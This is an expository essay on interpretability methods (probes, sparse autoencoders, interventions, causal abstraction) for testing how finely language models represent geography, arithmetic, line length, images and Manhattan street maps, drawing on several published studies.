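A failed probe shows only that one kind of predictor, trained on a given amount of data, couldn't recover the feature from one set of activations. The activations may still contain the information in a form that the probe can't extract. In Alchemy, the linear probe recovered 7.6 percent of complete states from BART, but a much larger network trained to write out the state from the same activations recovered 53.5 percent. The larger network recovered none from an untrained version of BART, so it wasn't computing the states by itself.

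Zhang found an even larger gap in DIAMOND, another simulator of Atari games. At one layer, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of −0.27, worse than always guessing the average position. A small nonlinear network got 0.91. DIAMOND passes some nearly raw image information directly to its later layers, and a nonlinear probe may be able to find the ball in a picture by itself. To rule this out, the evaluator should train the same kind of probe on the raw pixels.

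A linear probe can fail to predict a feature even when the activations contain everything needed to calculate it. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) describes a linear probe that read the activations for two places and predicted the distance between them with an R² of only 0.20. But distance is not a linear function of coordinates. Suppose the activations contain the exact coordinates of both places, and the places are spread evenly over a square map. If we reflect both places through the centre, every coordinate changes sign but the distance stays the same, so the best linear prediction is just the average distance, with an R² of 0.

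A probe's failure is more informative if the evaluator has also tried several layers, more training data and a nonlinear probe, and has shown that the same probe can succeed at something similar. If a probe recovers the countries of 5,000 cities but not their positions within each country, the evaluator can at least rule out having taken activations from the wrong token. To check whether unclear names such as "City Hall" explained their low score in New York, Gurnee and Tegmark added to the prompt that the place was in the city. This made little or no difference.

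These checks can't prove that the information is absent, since a more complex probe might still find it. For many purposes that doesn't matter, because if extracting the information takes a large network and thousands of labelled examples, the model's own later layers may not be able to extract it either. Testing whether they can requires an intervention.

### Filtering the activations

Researchers can also remove some of the detail from the activations, instead of changing the labels, and see which probes still work. *Language Through a Prism* (Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman, 2020) did this with BERT, an early language model. Each neuron in BERT has a value at every token of a text, and a standard calculation called the discrete cosine transform rewrites this sequence of values as a sum of waves. Some waves change from one token to the next, and others take hundreds of tokens to rise and fall.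 The researchers kept one range of waves, removed the others, converted the result back into activations and trained probes on them.

Fast waves worked well for predicting a word's part of speech and poorly for predicting a document's topic, while slow waves did the opposite. Waves in between worked best for identifying the purpose of an utterance in a conversation, such as asking a question. The method can therefore separate information about words, sentences and whole documents.

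But the length of text that a signal covers is different from how much detail it carries. In a guidebook chapter about Mill Lane, the exact address stays the same for hundreds of tokens, so slow waves could carry it. In a list that alternates between French and Japanese cities, the country changes with every name, so fast waves would carry it, even though a country is much less specific than an address. Spectral filtering alone therefore can't show that a model's picture of the world is coarse.

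For geography, it makes more sense to filter by how quickly a signal changes across the map. A mathematical analysis in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) suggests that the main components of the activations for places or dates are waves over space or time, with the broadest first. The paper also shows that a linear probe can recover coordinates even after a filter removes the finer waves. Latitude changes smoothly from south to north, so a few broad waves can approximate it. But two towns on either side of a border may have almost the same values in those waves. Because a probe can fit coordinates well even when the activations hold very little fine detail, an evaluator should repeat the test with labels that differ between neighbouring places.

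### Dictionaries of different sizes

A probe can find only the features that somebody thought to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* are small networks that look for features without labels. One takes an activation x, calculates a list of feature strengths f, and uses them to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)  
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers choose the number of features, called the *dictionary size*, before training. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature to try to identify what it represents.

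A larger dictionary usually gives finer features. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on the same small language model. A dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 features had three for base64. One responded mainly to digits, another mainly to letters, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. The paper calls this *feature splitting*.

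Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that models represent places as a mesh with several levels of detail, and that larger models add finer levels, such as neighbourhoods. They suggest looking for this mesh with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder with a small dictionary might have a feature for France, and one with a larger dictionary might have features for Paris, Brittany and Provence. These features would be useful evidence, but their number wouldn't measure the model's resolution, because the model's activations are the same whichever dictionary the researcher uses. The small dictionary may lack a feature for Paris only because it has too few features, and a large enough dictionary can split a feature in ways that make no difference to the model.

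In larger dictionaries, coarse features can also fail to activate on some of the inputs they should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found features that seemed to represent words beginning with a certain letter but stayed inactive for some of those words. A more specific feature, such as one for the word "short", carried the first-letter information instead. They call this *feature absorption*. Similarly, a feature for France might stay inactive for Paris because the Paris feature already carries the information that Paris is French. An evaluator who looked only at the France feature would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent Paris as French.

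Matryoshka sparse autoencoders are an attempt to prevent this. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones. The first 1,000 features might have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first 4,000, and so on. Because the early features have to cover Paris without help from a later one, training encourages them to stay general. Matryoshka dictionaries had less absorption than ordinary ones and were better at isolating chosen concepts, but they rebuilt the activations slightly less accurately. They make it easier to compare coarse and fine features, although the researcher still decides how many levels there are.

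Each of these methods varies something different, and each can mislead in its own way:

| Method | What it varies | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for continent, country and coordinates | Resolution of the labels | The probe learns where countries are and seems to find coordinates |
| Leaving out whole regions | Distance between training and test cases | A probe that can't convert the model's layout into coordinates makes the layout seem absent |
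| Linear and nonlinear probes | How much the probe can calculate | The probe memorises or works out the feature itself |
| Description length | Number of labels the probe learns from | Information that is plain in the input seems to be the model's work |
| Scores for single items and whole states | Unit of scoring | Items that rarely change hide errors in those that do |
| Keeping only the main components | Fineness of signals across the map | A good fit for coordinates seems to show local detail |
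| Spectral filtering | Length of text a signal covers | A slowly changing signal seems to be a coarse one |
| Sparse autoencoders | Number of features | Split features seem to be distinctions that the model uses |

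## Does the model use the detail that can be read from it?

A probe might locate Marseille to within 20 km from a model's activations, even if the model answers every question about the city using much cruder information, such as its being in the south of France. The layers of a transformer pass on most of what they receive, so a detail can travel through the network even if nothing later responds to it. The probe's score doesn't distinguish this case from ones where later layers can use the detail but compute the answer another way, or where the question doesn't need the detail.

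An intervention can test whether the model uses the detail that a probe can read, and how finely it uses it. Suppose a researcher can shift the model's represented position of Marseille eastward without changing anything else, and then asks the model whether Montpellier or Nice is nearer to Marseille. Montpellier is nearer, at about 125 km in a straight line compared with 160 km for Nice, but the two would be equally far away if Marseille were 18 km further east. A model that uses accurate positions should therefore switch its answer to Nice once the shift passes about 18 km. If it switches only after 100 km, the later layers may be using the position only roughly, even if a probe can read it precisely. The model might also just place Nice too far east, so the researcher should repeat the test with many pairs of cities. If the model never switches, this representation probably plays no part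 in the answer.

The researcher has to ask a question whose answer should change with the shift. If the question is which country Marseille is in, the answer should be France at both positions, so an unchanged answer is not evidence about resolution.

A large shift can also produce activations that no real input would cause, so the answer may change only because the network has stopped working properly. Researchers guard against this by making a random change of the same size for comparison, or by copying activations from a run on a different real input. An unchanged answer isn't conclusive either, because later layers can sometimes restore information that an intervention removed.

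### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified stand-in for the model from interpretable features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and followed which features activated which others. To learn what each feature responds to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel pathways that a model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the rough size of the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to one for sums near 92. The other pathway tracks only the last digits. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95. Almost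 no features represent the complete answer until the last layers.

Both pathways represent the sum coarsely, in different ways, but neither misrepresents it. The feature in the first pathway responds to a range of sums that includes 95, so its content is something like "about 92", which is true of the actual sum, 95. "Ends in 5" is also true, although it doesn't distinguish 95 from 15.

A simple calculation shows why the two together are enough. If the rough estimate is within 5 of the true sum, only one number that close to the estimate can have the right last digit. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the candidates are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the nearest. If the estimate were 89, the nearest candidate would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten. So on this account the rough pathway has a tolerance of just under 5, provided the other pathway gets the digit exactly right.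 (The network adds up support for different answers instead of applying this rule literally, so its real tolerance may differ.)

Other questions about the same sum need only one of the pathways. The rough estimate shows whether the sum is more than 50, and the last digit shows whether it is odd. An evaluator who found only the rough pathway would conclude that the model's representation is too coarse for exact addition, even though the model gives the exact answer.

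The researchers also found the last-digit features active in text that contains no explicit sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, which again adds a number ending in 9 to one ending in 6. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matches that of 9 plus 9 and the decade stayed the same, as expected if the feature affects only the last digit.

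This is good evidence, but it comes from a single citation. The intervention matters because the stand-in reproduces the model's activations imperfectly (the largest version for this model had a normalised error of about 22 percent), so a pathway found in the stand-in may not exist in the model. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

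### Counting characters to the end of a line

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width. To predict where such a line will break, a language model has to track how many characters the line contains, although it receives only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

In the main example, lines can be up to 50 characters long. The last line has reached 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum". With the space before it, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model has to start a new line. If the next word were "tin", the line would reach only 46. Undercounting the line by one character would make "aluminum" seem to fit.

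Yet no single feature is anywhere near that precise. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the number of characters so far, each active over a wide range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts two features are active at once, and their relative strengths narrow down the position. As a simplified illustration, suppose one feature peaks at 45, its neighbour peaks at 55, and each fades evenly as the count moves away from its peak. Strengths of 0.7 and 0.3 then indicate a count of

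0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 55 = 48

The researchers could use these ten features alone to closely reconstruct the average activations for all 150 counts they studied. The ranges widen as the count increases, so an evaluator should test long lines separately from short ones.

After layer 1, a linear probe recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, while probes that had to pick the exact count from 150 options had a typical error of 5 characters. These results are compatible. If the counts have a standard deviation of 40, an R² of 0.985 leaves a typical error of √0.015 × 40, or about 4.9 characters. An estimate that imprecise would be useless for deciding whether "aluminum" fits, so either the model makes such decisions badly or its later layers have more precise information to work with.

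The study found a mechanism that could give the model a fine measurement of the distance to the end of the line. Attention has many parallel parts, called *heads*, and some of them compare the current character count with the width of an earlier line. Each of these heads responds most strongly at a particular distance from the end of the line. One head produces similar outputs when there are 5 characters left and when there are 17. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and again between 15 and 20. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs is different at every distance, and its values are fairly evenly spaced, so the heads together measure the distance more precisely than any one of them does.

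The model places the counts along a curve that winds through about six dimensions, rather than storing the count as one number that grows with the length of the line. Gurnee and colleagues argue that with 150 counts on a straight line, either the highest values would have to be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish reliably. The curve keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart without any of the values becoming very large.

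To test whether the model uses the count, the researchers first removed the directions that carry it. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. They then took the prompt about aluminum and replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count. By repeating this for a range of counts, they could change whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six-dimensional part. The word "aluminum", its space and the full stop after it need ten characters, so a model that counted perfectly would keep the word on the line at 40 characters or fewer. The researchers could also control the line break by altering the model's representation of how many characters were left.

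A sweep like this could also establish how finely a model uses geographic information. It worked here because the researchers knew which quantity to change. Their first probes and interventions had little success, and they later realised that they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the token's position and the line width. A failed intervention can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable.

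The model's final comparison, at least as the researchers describe it, is imperfect. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, which means that given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, it ranks them correctly 91 percent of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model can't always predict the next word.

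### Does the network follow the proposed algorithm?

The account of line breaking amounts to an algorithm: count the characters, subtract the count from the line width, and compare the result with the length of the next word. The theory of *causal abstraction* states what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues give the general condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

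L is the network and H is the algorithm. The function τ maps the network's activations to values of the algorithm's variables, and ω maps each intervention i on the network to an intervention on the algorithm. The condition holds if running the network under i and then applying τ to the outcome gives the same result as running the algorithm under ω(i).

The circuit that served earlier to illustrate misrepresentation is a convenient algorithm to test. B₁ and B₂ show whether the first and last pairs of inputs match, and the output C shows whether B₁ equals B₂. Geiger and colleagues describe a small neural network that implements it. Two of its neurons, which we can call h₃ and h₄, compare the last two inputs:

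h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)  
h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Both neurons are 0 if the inputs match; otherwise one is 1 and the other is 0. The proposed translation sets B₂ to 1 when the two neurons are equal.

An *interchange intervention*, the technique that changed the answer from Berlin to Paris in the earlier example, can test this:

1. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 0.
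2. Run it on 0, 0, 1, 1 and save the values of h₃ and h₄, which are both 0.
3. Run it on 1, 1, 0, 1 again, but overwrite h₃ and h₄ with the saved values.

According to the algorithm, B₂ should now be 1, equal to B₁, so the output should be 1. The network does output 1. The 16 possible inputs can be paired in 256 ways, and the network passes the test for every pair. Because the inserted values come from real inputs, the test also avoids activations that the network would never produce.

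The network contains a detail that it doesn't use. When the last two inputs differ, h₃ and h₄ also record which input is 1, and a probe could read this without error. But the next layer uses only the sum of the two neurons, which depends only on whether the inputs match. Swapping the neurons' values from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0 therefore never changes the output. This swap is an interchange intervention, and it shows that the detail is unused, which a probe can't do.

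### Which translations should we allow?

The test's result depends on how someone chooses to translate between the network and the algorithm. Philosophers faced this problem long before causal abstraction was applied to neural networks. According to Geiger and colleagues, early accounts such as Hilary Putnam's in 1967 required only some mapping under which changes in a physical system match the steps of a computation. A series of *triviality arguments* persuaded many philosophers that this requirement was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have suitable parts whose causal relations match those in the computation.

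Causal abstraction adds interventions to the test, but the same objection applies if the translation between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables can be any function. A complicated enough translation could match almost any network to almost any algorithm, because the translation itself would perform the computation.

A second circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows how a component can hold readable information that the circuit doesn't use. One component, D₁, is 1 if the first two inputs match. Another, D₂, calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Nothing depends on D₁, so changing it alone never affects the output.

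To translate this circuit into the original one, let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. The translation loses no information and satisfies the formal condition exactly. Under it, the circuit counts as getting its answer from B₁ and B₂, so the match between the first two inputs seems to affect the output after all.

Suppose D₁ and D₂ are both 1, so B₁ and B₂ are 1. To change B₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 1, we have to change D₁ to 0 and make D₂ equal to it. Because D₂ is the final answer, the intervention that supposedly changes only the match between two inputs also changes the answer, so the output changes accordingly.

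Testing the translation on new inputs wouldn't expose this, since it works on all of them, but a stricter rule does. Under what Geiger and colleagues call *constructive abstraction*, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to its own separate set of parts in the network. The translation breaks this rule because it uses D₁ for both B₁ and B₂. The small neural network satisfies it, since B₁ and B₂ correspond to different neurons.

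In a language model, though, the rule is too strict if "parts" means individual neurons, because the model spreads most features across many neurons. Researchers have to re-describe the activations before looking for the algorithm's variables, and each re-description they allow makes it easier to find a match. One option is to allow only simple ones, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do in their definition of a world model. This rules out the most contrived matches but could miss information that a network stores in a complicated way and still uses.

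Geiger and colleagues think that questions about which translations to accept are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. This gives a practical test for large networks, where nobody can check every input. The researcher fits the translation on some inputs, then uses it unchanged to predict what interventions will do on others. A translation that has merely memorised the right answers should fail. As with probes, the researcher should also check that an equally flexible translation doesn't work on an untrained network.

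The choice of translation matters even more for claims about fine detail. A flexible translation can calculate the exact position of Marseille from activations that don't contain it in usable form, then write the matching answer back into the network. To claim that the model uses positions to within 20 km, a researcher should therefore show that a small change, made with a simple translation, changes the answers to several different questions.

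### What changes when a prompt contains solved examples?

In Matsutani and colleagues' study of word grids, solved examples made the models rely more on a grid that a probe could read about equally well with or without the examples.

The words were fruit names. Each problem gave a walk of 48 to 80 fruits and a few example pairs that showed a move of two steps in a fixed direction. The model had to apply the same move to another fruit. The researchers excluded problems where the answer appeared exactly two places before or after the starting fruit in the walk, so that the model couldn't succeed by copying the fruit at that position. They tested three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on five layouts, with 300 problems per layout.

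Solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy for every combination of model and layout, though accuracy levelled off as the number of examples approached 32. Examples from a differently shaped grid also helped, which suggests that the models were learning something about how to approach the problem, since no example contained the layout they needed.

The grid information also moved to different directions in the activations when the prompt included examples. A probe trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, though a new probe could recover the grid from either kind. An evaluator who reused one probe for both could easily conclude, wrongly, that the examples had created or destroyed the map. Matsutani and colleagues think the new directions are easier for the later layers to read. In the middle and later layers, the models also attended relatively more to the walk and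 less to the pairs that define the move.

The evidence that the models relied more on the grid came from erasing it from the activations. For most layouts, the probe used only two of several thousand dimensions, and erasing those might leave copies elsewhere that later layers could use to restore the grid. The researchers therefore ran 20 rounds, each time training a new probe and erasing what it found. They describe the models' use of the grid as greater after solved examples but "still partial".

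Part of the improvement probably comes from elimination rather than from using the grid. On the 4-by-4 layout, the prompt gives six pairs before the question. A fruit that starts one pair can never end another, because a two-step move always goes from one half of the grid to the other. The model can therefore rule out the twelve fruits in the pairs and the one in the question, which leaves three. Picking one of those at random is right a third of the time without any map, compared with one time in sixteen for a guess among all the fruits. Solved examples might teach a model this shortcut, and Matsutani and colleagues accept that elimination accounts for some of the gains.

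The erasure also can't show how detailed a map the models use, because it removes the whole layout at once. A model that represented only which half of the grid each fruit was in would also do worse after the erasure. To test for finer detail, a researcher could replace the starting fruit's represented position with its neighbour's. If the model uses exact positions, its answer should also move by one cell.

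Solved examples also improved performance on other tasks, including web navigation, visual puzzles and predicting legal moves in Othello. The erasure experiment didn't cover these tasks, so the improvement could have a different cause. In Othello, for instance, choosing an empty square at random gives a legal move 41 percent of the time, so a model could improve a good deal just by learning to avoid occupied squares.

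### Where does a picture lose its detail?

A multimodal model can lose detail at more points than a text-only model. Suppose it is given a photograph of a beagle and, when asked for the breed, answers only "a dog". The image encoder may have failed to distinguish beagles from similar breeds. The connecting layer may have dropped the distinction on the way to the language model. Or the language model may have received the information but not used it.

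To find out, an evaluator can train the same kind of probe for breeds at each stage and compare the results with the model's answers. Here are three hypothetical models that all name the right breed half the time:

| Model | Probe on encoder | Probe after connecting layer | Model's answers | Likely place of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 51% | 50% | Image encoder |
| B | 90% | 54% | 50% | Connecting layer |
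| C | 90% | 88% | 50% | Language model |

Higher-resolution photographs or a better encoder might help model A but would probably do little for model C. Even for C, the table doesn't prove that the language model ignores the breed. It may use the breed to tell two dogs apart and lack only the names. To test this with an interchange intervention, the evaluator could replace the beagle's activations with a basset hound's and ask which of two other photographs shows the same breed. If the answer changes to the basset hound, the model uses the breed. If only a swap with a cat changes the answer, it uses a coarser distinction.

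Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used a related intervention called *steering*. For each concept, they collected 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the difference in the model's activations. They then added this average difference to the activations while the model processed another input, and checked whether the model's output text mentioned the concept. The table gives averages over six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using the layer where steering worked best. Spread measures how evenly the effect is distributed over the layers, from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (perfectly even).

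| Type of concept | Examples | Success rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | happiness, disgust | 75.4% | 0.341 |
| Entity | cat, apple | 58.7% | 0.071 |
| Visual style | cartoon, Picasso | 25.7% | 0.338 |
| Abstract concept | justice, danger | 25.3% | 0.429 |

These figures show that the later layers can respond to visual information in this form, which a probe alone couldn't establish. They also show that the best place to intervene depends on the concept. Changing only one layer could affect a model's mention of a cat, or have no effect if it was the wrong layer.

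The low score for abstract concepts is harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models represent these concepts less distinctly. But many of their images for entities came from datasets of edited pictures, where paired images can be nearly identical except for one object. For abstract concepts, they chose stock photographs. Two photographs that differ in "danger" probably differ in many other ways, so the average difference may isolate the concept less well.

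To measure resolution with this method, a researcher would have to steer with increasingly specific concepts, such as "dog", "hound" and "beagle", and see whether the model's descriptions become correspondingly specific. Comparing "justice" with "apple" wouldn't test this, because "justice" is more abstract than "apple", not a less detailed version of it.

When Deng and colleagues subtracted a concept instead of adding it, they could stop the model from mentioning it, but the concept's internal activations rose. So an answer that omits "beagle" is poor evidence that the model no longer represents the breed.

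Their last experiment used geometry problems with an extra line drawn on the diagram to make the solution easier. The models recognised how the line related to the rest of the figure but did not use it to solve the problem. What these models took from the picture would be detailed enough for a task that asks whether two lines are parallel. More detail wouldn't help them solve the geometry problems, because they already had the relation they needed.

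## Can a model do its task well with a wrong map?

Models failed the geometry problems despite having the right information, but a model can also succeed with much worse information than its answers suggest. The best-known example is from 2024, when Vafa and colleagues trained networks to give directions through Manhattan. One network found the shortest route almost every time, but a single forced turn usually ruined its directions.

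### Learning Manhattan from directions

The researchers used a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 connections between them. They turned routes on this map into sequences, each with a start, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. The networks learned to predict the next item in these sequences. They never received the map itself or any coordinates. There were three sets of training routes, with a separate network for each:

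- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest way between the pickup and drop-off points of a real taxi ride.
- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million routes, each the shortest after the researchers had added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic.
- *Random walks*: 91 million routes that start at a random intersection and take random legal turns. The destination is wherever the walk happens to end.

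The researchers then asked the networks for routes between pairs of places that hadn't appeared together in training. Between 96 and 99 percent of the routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. Nearly all of the networks' top-ranked turns were legal. A linear probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the three networks' activations in 91, 92 and 99 percent of cases. All three networks appeared to have learned the map when judged by the tests used in earlier studies of board games.

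### Same place, different place

Vafa and colleagues base their own tests on the logic of the Myhill-Nerode theorem. *Compression* measures whether a network responds the same way to two routes that lead to the same state. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same legal continuations, however they got there. *Distinction* measures whether the network responds differently to routes that lead to different states.

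A network gives every turn some probability, so the researchers need a rule for which turns it "accepts". They count a continuation as accepted if every turn in it has a probability above a threshold ε, which they set at 0.01. Take two routes s₁ and s₂ that lead to states q₁ and q₂. Let B be the true boundary between the states, the sequences that distinguish them only at the last move. Let Bₘ be the network's own boundary, the sequences that it accepts after s₁ but rejects after s₂, again only because of the last move. Then

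precision = share of Bₘ that is legal from q₁ but not from q₂  
recall = share of B that the network accepts after s₁ but not after s₂

For compression, q₁ and q₂ are the same state, so any distinction the network makes between them is wrong. A pair of routes scores 1 if the network makes no distinction and 0 if it makes any. In practice, the researchers sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after the first route and check whether it accepts all of them after the second.

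| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores for the first two networks are hard to interpret, because the test can't separate a turn that a network represents as illegal from a legal turn that it would never recommend. Suppose a network predicts shortest paths perfectly. At a corner where the shortest route goes north, it gives almost no probability to a legal turn south, so the test counts that turn as rejected. If south is illegal at a second corner, the network rejects it there too, so it appears not to distinguish the two corners.

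Compression doesn't have this problem. The shortest continuation depends only on the corner and the destination, so a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give the same answer whichever way the taxi had come. The scores of 0.10 and 0.05 are therefore better evidence that something is wrong. However, the researchers built the test routes by walking randomly backwards from the shared corner, and such routes can wander in ways that no shortest path does.

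The random-walk network's score of 0.50 sounds worse than it is. If each of the 30 continuations has 40 turns, comparing one pair of routes covers 1,200 turns, and a single disagreement fails the pair. If disagreements are independent, a network that agrees on 99.94 percent of turns will fail about half the pairs. On a test that looked only one turn ahead, the same network scored 100 percent.

The threshold, ε, also makes a large difference. In a smaller run, the random-walk network's compression score rose from 0.16 at a threshold of 0.1 to 0.46 at 0.01, 0.79 at 0.0001 and 0.99 at 0.000001. Vafa and colleagues reply that no threshold makes the network look right on every measure, since its distinction recall falls to 0.11 at the lowest one. But at 0.0001 its distinction precision is 1.00 and its recall is 0.97, which is hard to call incoherent. The case against the shortest-path network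 is much stronger, because it scores between 0.29 and 0.36 on all three measures at that threshold. An evaluator should report results at several thresholds. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which tests a different training method on the Manhattan routes, uses the original threshold of 0.01 for its distinction scores.

### What happens after a wrong turn

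Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the networks could handle detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one that left a way to reach the destination in fewer than 100 moves. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
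| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The average shortest path in the training data has about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a detour, about 32 percent of routes of this length have at least one detour. The shortest-path network failed on 31 percent of routes. The standard error is about five points, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the network, which could give excellent directions from the start of a journey, failed on nearly every route with a detour.

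The random-walk network completed nearly every route with 10 percent of its turns replaced, or about five turns on a route of average training length. Even when the researchers always substituted the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, it completed 93 percent of routes with half the turns replaced and 51 percent with three quarters replaced. This is partly because random turns are normal in a random walk, whereas they give the network trained on shortest paths a history unlike any in its training data.

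A passenger in a hurry should still choose the shortest-path network if no streets are closed, because the random-walk network's routes often pass the destination and loop back before stopping. A delivery company that has to deal with roadworks would prefer the random-walk network, whose routes are slow but arrive. Neither could choose by the percentage of legal turns, which was almost the same for both networks.

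### An impossible street map

The study's most famous result is a street map that Vafa and colleagues drew from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk network. They tried to draw a map that would make all the routes possible. It has some streets that head in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over the blocks in between. Oddly, this map came from the one network that handles detours well.

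The drawing method explains some of this. The algorithm keeps the real intersections and follows real streets as long as it can. When a route makes an illegal turn, the algorithm invents a street of up to half a mile, choosing the end point from which it can follow the most later turns. All the invented streets go onto one map, so a small share of bad routes can fill it with false streets. The routes were also harder than usual. The researchers chose starts and destinations at random from all over Manhattan, and about 80 percent of the routes were valid, compared with over 95 percent for pairs like those in training.

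The algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto its map, although only about 1,280 were invalid. It allowed at most four streets out of each intersection, so false streets probably took slots that several hundred valid routes needed. With a limit of eight, failures fell to 1,491.

To check whether a few isolated mistakes could explain the tangled map, the researchers took correct routes, mislabelled one turn in each of 20 percent of them, and drew a map from those. It looked much more like Manhattan, which rules out isolated mistakes. But after a mislabelled turn, the rest of the route still fits the real streets, so the algorithm can repair it with a short street to the correct next corner. If a network loses track of where the taxi is, its later turns may fit no nearby corner at all. A network with a perfect map could therefore produce the same tangle if it was wrong about which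 corner the taxi was on.

### A good map and a lost taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and concluded that this is roughly what happens. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many routes passing through it and subtracted the overall average to get the intersection's characteristic pattern. Matching the network's activations to the nearest average identified the taxi's current intersection 99.7 percent of the time.

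To test whether the network uses these patterns, the researchers removed the pattern for the taxi's real corner and added the pattern for another corner next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new corner. When they added the pattern for a random intersection instead, the network chose that turn in 8 percent of cases.

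The evidence for streets is good but weaker. The researchers inserted the pattern for one corner, gave the network a move, and checked which corner's pattern grew most. For 77 percent of streets, it was the pattern for the correct next corner. A linear probe recovered the next corner 89 percent of the time at intersections it hadn't been trained on. The network's activations therefore represent most of the street map, which the impossible drawing reflects poorly.

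The network goes wrong because its patterns for different intersections overlap. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with activations of 1,600 numbers, and 90 percent of the variation among the patterns lies in only 244 dimensions. On long routes far from the destination, which are rare in training, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. The network may then output a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but illegal at the real one. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test behind the drawing, illegal turns occurred on 8.5 percent of routes, and this confusion contributed to most of them. The network reached 81 percent of destinations, so many of the failures were legal routes that ran out of moves.

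Most confusions between intersections do no immediate harm. For 91 percent of intersections, the network's internal pattern is closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to the average for any other group. If the network confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, it still picks a legal turn, and it can often recover because it also uses earlier steps to track its position. Grouping intersections by their legal turns is the coarsest grouping that is enough to name legal next moves, but this network also distinguishes individual intersections.

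A low compression score can mean that the network loses track of its position on a long journey, even if it correctly represented the corner that both routes reached. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same corner, and the activations indicated the correct corner after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. The problems arose later, during the continuations from that corner. When the researchers moved the destination further away without changing the routes to the corner, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

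The explanation is probably incomplete. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the correct corner after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on their version of the detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent. Many failures remained, perhaps because the correction was crude or something else also goes wrong.

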